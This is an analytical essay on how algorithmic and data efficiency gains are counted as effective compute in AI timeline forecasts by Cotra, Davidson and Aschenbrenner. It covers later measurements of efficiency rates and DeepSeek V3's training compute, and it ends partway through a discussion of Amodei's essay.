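# How efficiency gains bear on compute-based AI forecasts and takeoff models

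## How the three forecasts count efficiency gains as extra compute

One way to forecast advanced AI is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimate when someone could afford that much. During training, a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. The total computation used in training is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. These quantities are so large that forecasters usually express them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

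A developer can get a stronger model through more chips or through efficiency gains. An efficiency gain is a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, and it comes from better algorithms or data. Three influential forecasts treat efficiency gains as if they were additional hardware: Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024). Cotra and Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI.

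Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the bookkeeping out as an identity:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software efficiency here is relative to a base year. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms, then software efficiency in 2025 is ten.

Suppose a developer has $50 million, and chips deliver 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The money buys 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also 10²⁵ of effective compute with base-year software. If a new algorithm then halves the compute needed for any given result, software efficiency rises from 1 to 2, and the same $50 million yields 2 × 10²⁵ of effective compute. The developer could also have reached that figure with the old algorithm by spending $100 million on twice as many chips. The forecaster predicts the same model in both cases.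 Because effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency, the growth rates of the three factors add, so one can sum the orders of magnitude (OOMs) from each.

### Cotra's anchors and her efficiency input

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Cotra explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she meant a model whose copies would together make economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She needed to estimate how much training compute such a model would require with 2020 algorithms, and when that much compute would become affordable.

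For the requirement she turned to the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the brain at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, on the reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations when it does. Cotra added one OOM, mainly because human designs tend to work less well than evolved ones. Three of her six anchors, the neural network anchors, then use the formula

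training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the compute the model uses per second of human-speed thought, about 10¹⁶. P is its number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. The bracket gives the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs, with α around 0.8. H is the horizon length, the seconds of thought before the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded. For a model that predicts the next word, H might be a second. For one that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and learns only at the end whether it won, H is 600. Each thousandfold increase in H adds three OOMs to the training compute. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and split the family into short, medium and long horizons because of it.

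The lifetime anchor instead starts from the computation one brain performs while growing to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then raised that figure by several OOMs. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. The genome anchor falls between these two and assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Together, the possible requirements span about 22 OOMs. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

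Whether the required compute is affordable depends on three inputs, which Epoch AI, a research group, summarises in a 2022 guide to the report. The first two are the price of compute, which halves about every two and a half years, and spending on one training run, which grows until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. The third is the efficiency gain, which Cotra applied to the requirement rather than the supply. The comparison comes out the same either way. If efficiency has risen by a factor A, the requirement divided by A is affordable exactly when A times the affordable compute meets the original requirement.

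Her main evidence on A was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown took six leading open-source models, dating from 2012 to 2019, for ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. They retrained each model until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 entry, and recorded the FLOP this took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had, which corresponds to a halving about every 16 months.

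Cotra assumed longer halving times than this rate implies, and she gave each anchor its own rate and its own ceiling on total gains. Scott Alexander quotes her reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score, which large groups of researchers could optimise for directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers trying to reduce the compute it needs would have to work on proxies, and a trick that helps image classifiers might not help a transformative model. Halving the compute might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

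| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Room for gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
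| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra's software multiplier therefore varies with the difficulty of the task, since she lets the required compute fall faster and further if the task turns out to be harder. Even her fastest rate is well below the one Hernandez and Brown measured. Over a seven-year span like theirs, a two-year halving time gives an 11-fold gain and a three-year halving time gives a 5-fold gain, compared with the 44-fold gain they found.

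The resulting distribution had a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, but it was sensitive to her inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her best guess of an 18% chance by 2036 with the 2% and 45% from her conservative and aggressive settings.

Cotra wrote that, of the four main components of her model, algorithmic efficiency was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". She knew of only two studies on it, Hernandez and Brown's and Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace's mostly predates deep learning, and Cotra relied on a colleague's summary that put its halving times at 13 to 36 months. Alexander has since said that Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of its kind at the time, which is nearly right. Cotra also told readers that there was massive room for judgment about the adjustment and that some would want to make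 it in the other direction, and her rate of efficiency gains did prove too slow.

### Aschenbrenner's count

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner measured the distance between two existing models and projected the same distance forward, rather than using the brain as a reference point. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. Training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 between them, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he attributed another 1 to 2 OOMs to better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. If effective compute grew by a similar amount in the four years after GPT-4, he argued, ability could make a similar jump, and it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

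His rates are about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for physical compute and about the same for algorithms. At that algorithmic rate, the compute needed for a fixed result halves roughly every seven months. Over four years that is a hundredfold gain, compared with a fourfold gain under Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Most of the gap between a forecast for the 2050s and one for 2027 comes from what each author thinks AGI requires, but the difference in assumed efficiency gains compounds every year.

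He estimated a total gain of 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. The yearly rates add up to only 4 OOMs, at 1 OOM a year for four years. The best guess seems to require physical compute to grow by close to 3 OOMs, which would take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called that plausible and an increase of 2 OOMs "very likely".

### Unhobbling as a multiplier

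Aschenbrenner left a third kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", out of the total. It covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in steps before it answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings teach a model to respond usefully; and "scaffolding", software that has a model plan, attempt and criticise a task in separate passes. He kept unhobbling separate partly because it is hard to express as a saving in compute. A better training algorithm produces a better base model, which is straightforward to count that way, but unhobbling draws out what the base model has already learned, often for a small fraction of the training cost. He also expected unhobbling to change the kind of product AI is, from a chatbot to something closer to a remote co-worker.

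He nevertheless expressed some gains as equivalent increases in compute. Chain of thought can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, human raters liked a small model with RLHF about as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it. An Epoch AI survey found that techniques such as scaffolding and tool use gave effective compute gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks.

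Multiplying these figures together would not give a meaningful total. A compute equivalent is the extra training compute that an unassisted model would have needed to match the assisted one on a particular test. The RLHF figure is based on raters' preferences and the chain-of-thought figure on mathematics, so their product doesn't correspond to any test. The techniques also overlap. A model that has learned through reinforcement to check its work gains less from scaffolding that makes it do so. And for some abilities, such as operating a computer, a bare text predictor may not catch up at any size, in which case no finite multiplier exists.

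Double counting can also occur when the efficiency rate already includes some unhobbling, as in one of Aschenbrenner's own illustrations. He points to the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, which fell by nearly 1,000 times in under two years. The starting point is Google's Minerva, which reached that score by answering every question 64 times and taking the majority answer. He estimates that GPT-4 did as well for about a twentieth of the cost, and much of that saving came from not having to sample 64 times. We can't tell from the price whether GPT-4 managed with one answer because its base model was better or because OpenAI had trained it to use what it knew. Anyone who took the fall in price as an efficiency rate and then added a bonus for unhobbling would therefore risk counting part of the improvement twice. (Aschenbrenner does caution that these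 are inference costs, which may not track training efficiency.) *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) similarly warns that three well-known estimates imply halving times of six to eight months, but the agreement is misleading because they measure different things.

Letting a model think for longer is also hard to count as an efficiency gain, because it uses more compute instead of saving any. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 experiment by Jones on the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of additional compute during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. Aschenbrenner speculated that if language models could use 4 more OOMs of compute for thinking, the effect might equal 3 more OOMs of training compute. That would be an enormous gain in capability, but the model would use the extra thinking compute each time it ran, and the identity has no term for that.

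A forecaster can therefore express unhobbling as a multiplier, within limits. A careful one would compare the complete old recipe with the complete new one on a single task, including prompts and tools, assign one factor to the difference, and record the inference cost separately. The factor would hold only for that task. Aschenbrenner's total of 3 to 6 OOMs mostly avoids the trap, because his 0.5 OOMs a year rests on studies of image classification and language modelling, where scaffolding and tools play little part. But the total therefore leaves out unhobbling, which he thought might, together with training efficiencies, account for the larger part of progress.

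### Can a new paradigm be a discount?

Davidson, by contrast, counts all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute. He can do this because he assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps a vast one, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. Software progress since then only lowers that amount. Cotra held a weaker form of this view, with about 90% confidence, and separately considered the chance that a breakthrough would make an impossible training run feasible. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method from her report to Davidson's model and on to later ones.

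Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), much of which is an imagined argument between himself and a character named OpenPhil. Lowering a compute estimate to account for a new method only makes sense if that method is a more efficient version of the old one. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a method to which Cotra's quantities might not even apply. For example, it might have a major component that is not a neural network, and then counting parameters and training examples would be little help in estimating how much compute it needs. "The problem is that the resource gets consumed differently", he wrote. His example was a forecaster in 2006 who estimates that AGI will take as much computation as evolution used. Yudkowsky said he would have rejected that estimate at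 the time, even without foreseeing that gradient descent, the method behind today's neural networks, would replace evolutionary search, because the estimate assumed a method for people with no idea how to design a mind.

A forecaster needs to know in advance how much compute a new paradigm will save, and a trend fitted to improvements within one method gives no obvious way to guess this. Cotra's own table arguably implies a size in OOMs for the move from evolutionary search to gradient descent, but that number is available only afterwards. I think this is the strong part of Yudkowsky's case. He also thought Cotra's method would tend to put AGI too late. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) paraphrases his reasoning: new paradigms should move training away from blind search and towards the way a child learns, which wastes less computation.

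Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He pointed out that Cotra had not assumed deep learning would be the method. She had argued that once the brute-force route becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A new paradigm would then bring the date forward, but her estimate would still hold as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky had already defended this reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also doubted that a new paradigm was as likely as Yudkowsky thought. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and if paradigms had changed more often before 2012, that was probably because the field was making less progress.

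A bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force route would work given enough compute. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, because he expected the GPT design, scaled up with the training techniques of the day, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender. The evidence has favoured Karnofsky on this point. Looking back in 2026, Alexander found that scaling had mostly continued to work and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had arrived, although he credits Yudkowsky with being right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late.

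Karnofsky's defence does not fully cover the headline forecast, though. Cotra recognised that her method had features of an upper bound, but she thought other considerations pushed the opposite way and advised readers to treat the output as a rough central estimate. If the assumed efficiency rate is too slow, the median of 2050 is wrong, whereas an upper bound would only be looser than necessary.

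## How fast efficiency has improved and what that did to the forecasts

Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Most later estimates are much higher, and one or two are more than ten times higher. But the later estimates are based on little data, and researchers now disagree about how much they reflect better algorithms.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

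The simpler method fixes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fits a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate quickly, so each line usually passes through only a handful of models. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, uses GPT-5 to show what can go wrong. It came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

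The other method assumes a formula that links compute, capability and time, and fits it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and fitted

loss = E + A/(q₁N)ᵅ + B/(q₂D)ᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss no model can get below. The efficiency terms q₁ and q₂ grow at a steady rate over time. If q₂ doubles, a model performs as if it had seen twice as much text. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Many later forecasts take their "3× a year" figure from this estimate. With updated data, Ho's interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

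The formula assumes that every lab has equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and the estimated rate comes out too low. If those labs instead collect less data because they can beat their competitors with a modest dataset, the estimate comes out too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether labs with better algorithms used more data or less.

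Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put β, which describes how much additional data helps, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so the fit may overstate the rate by a factor of nine. Correcting for this would reduce the headline estimate from a 3× yearly gain to about 1.13×, which is slower than Cotra assumed. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, but Ho has conceded that the criticism is potentially devastating.

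Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of the problem. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

To estimate k, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that software differences would not distort the result. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e raised to the power 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so the compute requirement fell about 6× a year. But they had only three Llama families. Two implied 4× and 5× a year, the third implied 20×, and the full range ran from 1× to 50×.

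These studies barely cover post-training, the stage in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to improve a model that has already learned to predict text. Labs publish almost nothing about how much compute they use for it. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and an unexplained, informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic. Neither figure establishes a trend, although much of the recent progress has come from post-training.

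Ho's best guess in February 2026, counting all stages of training, was an efficiency gain of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Other estimates vary about as widely. Aaron Scher's median is 16×, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60×. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates disagree more about this rate than about any other input to his model of AI research. A gain of several times a year seems likely, because different methods and individual comparisons point to it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. I would not put much weight on any more precise figure.

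### What the faster rate did to the forecasts

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it actually grew 10.7×. He took the measured figures from John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to update Davidson's model in 2025. Efficiency grew 3× a year instead of about 1.3×, and physical compute grew 3.6× (coincidentally the same as the forecast for effective compute) instead of the roughly 2.8× that the original assumptions imply.

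To see how much each error mattered, suppose that in 2020 AGI was 12 OOMs of effective compute away, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cross 12 OOMs |
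|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Efficiency at the ImageNet rate | 2.8× | 1.7× | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Efficiency corrected | 2.8× | 3× | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 11.7 |
| Efficiency at Ho's best guess | 3.6× | 10× | 36× | 7.7 |

Correcting efficiency alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years. If we correct physical compute first, efficiency accounts for only 6.2 of them, but it is still the larger error. With Cotra's original growth rates, this example would put AGI in about 2041. Her median was 2052 because her actual model also limited how far spending and efficiency could rise.

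The second row uses the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, before Cotra slowed it down. If she had kept that rate, the wait would have been 3.6 years shorter, so her adjustment caused a bit less than half of the efficiency error. Alexander attributes the rest to AlexNet's performance being an easy target. He says efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains.

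His explanation draws on a finding that the measured rate can vary by an order of magnitude with the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. Almost all of that difference comes from the hardest target, since the halving time at 84% was still 5.4 months. Even at 60%, which is slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, they found progress about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, so the difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation.

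The corrected forecast of 11.7 years is also uncertain. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, Ho's 80% interval for efficiency gives a range of 5.3 to 14 years. At 5.3 years, AGI would have arrived in 2025, so either efficiency improved more slowly than that forecast assumes or AGI was more than 12 OOMs away.

Alexander adds that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's write-up shows that the growth rates account for only part of that change. He raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5× a year in the original model (lower than Alexander's 3.6×) to about 12×, which alone moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

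The other change was to the compute required for full automation. Davidson had estimated that going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them would take about 6 OOMs of effective compute. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and calculated the remaining compute from that starting point. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and by itself moved the date to 2032. The two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built scenarios in which growth in compute slows as costs rise, or in which AI starts from a different level of automation. The mean date across these scenarios was 2030.

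Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and thinks anything from 1% to 10% is plausible. So the measured growth rates support a date in the mid-2030s in Davidson's model, while a date of 2030 depends on a further judgement about what 2024's AI models could do.

Crox also had to decide what caused the faster efficiency gains. Davidson's model calculates efficiency from research inputs, and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get 3× a year, Crox assumed that inputs grow 2.4× a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. This assumption attributes the entire gain to research, but some of it may have come from using more compute.

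### How much of the gain came from compute?

The estimate of 3× a year compounds to about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations responsible. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2×. A modern Transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×. Published estimates for innovations they didn't test add less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

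To explain the gap, they trained both architectures at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

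They identified one other gain that depends on scale. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. OpenAI's earlier rule had favoured larger models with less data, an approach that wastes the most compute in very large training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets and attribute a 352× efficiency gain to the Transformer, 3.7× to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× to everything else, for a combined gain of about 3,360×. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

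If this is right, part of what forecasters call efficiency comes from growth in compute. Even if researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer and simply trained larger ones each year, efficiency measured against an LSTM would have kept rising, by about 63% a year on Gundlach and colleagues' figures for one modern design. It would not have risen at all if the baseline were an ordinary Transformer.

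*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a toy model. Forecasters usually assume that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and they calculate A by dividing capability by T. Suppose the true formula is min(A, T) × T, so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. When good algorithms are plentiful, capability is T², so it would stall if compute stopped growing. But a forecaster who divides by T will conclude that algorithms have improved exactly as fast as compute has grown, and will expect them to keep improving even if compute stops growing.

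Davidson's model multiplies efficiency by physical compute. This still works for the past and for a future in which compute keeps growing at the old rate, but a forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly should expect slower efficiency gains too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the improvement at fixed compute comes from the switch to the Transformer.

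The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The largest Transformers in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485× or 35,860×, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which would make the gain smaller. The gain could also be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2× gain, while Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, increasing with scale.

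*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute and finds that technical progress most affects less capable models.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses these experiments to split progress into five kinds, the first of which is improvement to the core learning algorithm. He thinks such improvements, apart from the Transformer itself and the correct settings for it, have produced less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed. She may have been roughly right about architectures and learning algorithms, and wrong mainly about how much everything else would contribute.

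Byrnes's other categories are methods that let models handle longer texts, engineering that makes better use of particular chips, better data, and changes, such as reasoning, that are hard to express as efficiency gains. He doubts that chip-specific engineering can sustain an exponential trend, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, roughly 600× less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. He suggests that this reduction combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. The hardware and engineering gains don't reduce the FLOP count. Excluding them leaves 40× over seven years,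 or about 1.7× a year.

The cost of running models has also fallen quickly, but this is separate from the cost of training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year between 2024 and 2025. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model is cheap to run, but someone has to train the large one first, so the saving doesn't show that frontier training is getting 3× cheaper each year.

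Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data also accounts for most of the efficiency gains in training. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which is larger and includes many synthetic examples of the mathematics, code and exam questions that benchmarks test. He proposes training old and new architectures on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

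In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small experiment combining model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12× and better model recipes improved it 3.7×. The two gains overlapped, so the newest recipe and dataset together improved efficiency about 15× over the period (1.57× a year), less than the 44× that multiplying them would give.

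This doesn't refute the scale-dependence explanation, because an experiment this small would miss most of the gain from algorithms that work best at large scale. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from messier data. The two explanations also fit different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 2024 estimate, which used loss on standard texts. Data aimed at particular skills may reduce that loss only slightly but greatly raise benchmark scores, which the 2025 estimate used. Ho thinks both explanations matter, and that the one based on data better explains why models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

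If better data was the main cause, the efficiency trend depends less on growth in compute and more on whether labs can keep improving their data. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much filtering it again can help. Labs now also use synthetic data and pay experts to write examples, but the experiment did not cover either.

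## What DeepSeek showed about compute and efficiency

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 the next month. Both came close to the best American models on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. Some investors and journalists concluded that AI needed much less computing power than its developers had claimed. DeepSeek also published V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so anyone can calculate its training compute and compare it with the efficiency trend.

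### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek first trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are H100 chips with slower connections to one another. That took 2.664 million chip-hours over just under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 more and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

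The figure is therefore the cost of renting chips for the final run. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek states, earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the cost of training a model in the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning during post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training would hardly cover training that model as well.

To make R1, DeepSeek took V3's base model and had it attempt problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and science. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. This raised the accuracy of a first version, R1-Zero, on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the added training at 147,000 chip-hours and its cost at $294,000.

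Several techniques kept V3 cheap. Besides using a mixture-of-experts design, DeepSeek compressed the model's stored record of earlier text, trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and had the chips exchange data while they calculated. The last two save chip-hours without reducing the number of operations. In Davidson's identity, they raise FLOP per dollar, not software efficiency, so V3's FLOP count is a better test of the software efficiency trend than its price.

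### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so the main run used

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true figure, but Epoch AI checked the published details against each other and found no sign of this. The chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical maximum speed, so the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design.

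The table compares V3 with three earlier models, using compute estimates from Epoch AI. The last column gives the compute saving expected between each model's release and V3's if efficiency improved 3× a year.

| Earlier model | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of V3's compute | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.4× | 6.8× |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12× | 1.9× |
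| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12× | 1.6× |

V3's compute saving over GPT-4 almost exactly matches a trend of 3× a year. But V3 was the better model, so DeepSeek could presumably have matched GPT-4 with even less compute, which puts V3 somewhat ahead of that trend. Ho's best guess of 10× a year implies a 56× saving over the same 21 months. V3 would match that only if its extra capability were worth another factor of about nine in compute.

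GPT-4 is a fairer comparison for V3 than Llama 3.1 405B. An efficiency trend should track the most efficient models of each date, and Llama 3.1 405B was not one of them. Meta had used a conventional design that uses every parameter to process every token, and Epoch AI points out that the Llama 3 series lacked many of V3's architectural improvements. V3's twelvefold saving over Llama in five months would compound to roughly 350× in a year, but most of that saving reflects how far Meta was from the best methods of mid-2024. GPT-4 was a leading model when it came out, and it preceded V3 by 21 months, so a difference between the two labs distorts the yearly rate much less than it does over five months.

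GPT-4o isn't independent evidence for the Llama comparison, although it seems to support it. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute, including Llama. When Epoch AI tested this method on DeepSeek's previous model, V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. If the GPT-4o estimate is too high by the same factor, GPT-4o used about 2.5 times as much compute as V3, which is close to the trend.

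### Amodei's case that DeepSeek was on schedule

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* about a week after R1 came out, and in it he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about 4× a year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less to train. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by an amount equivalent to another factor of about 2 in cost, so a saving of 8× would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3's actual saving was probably no more than 8×.

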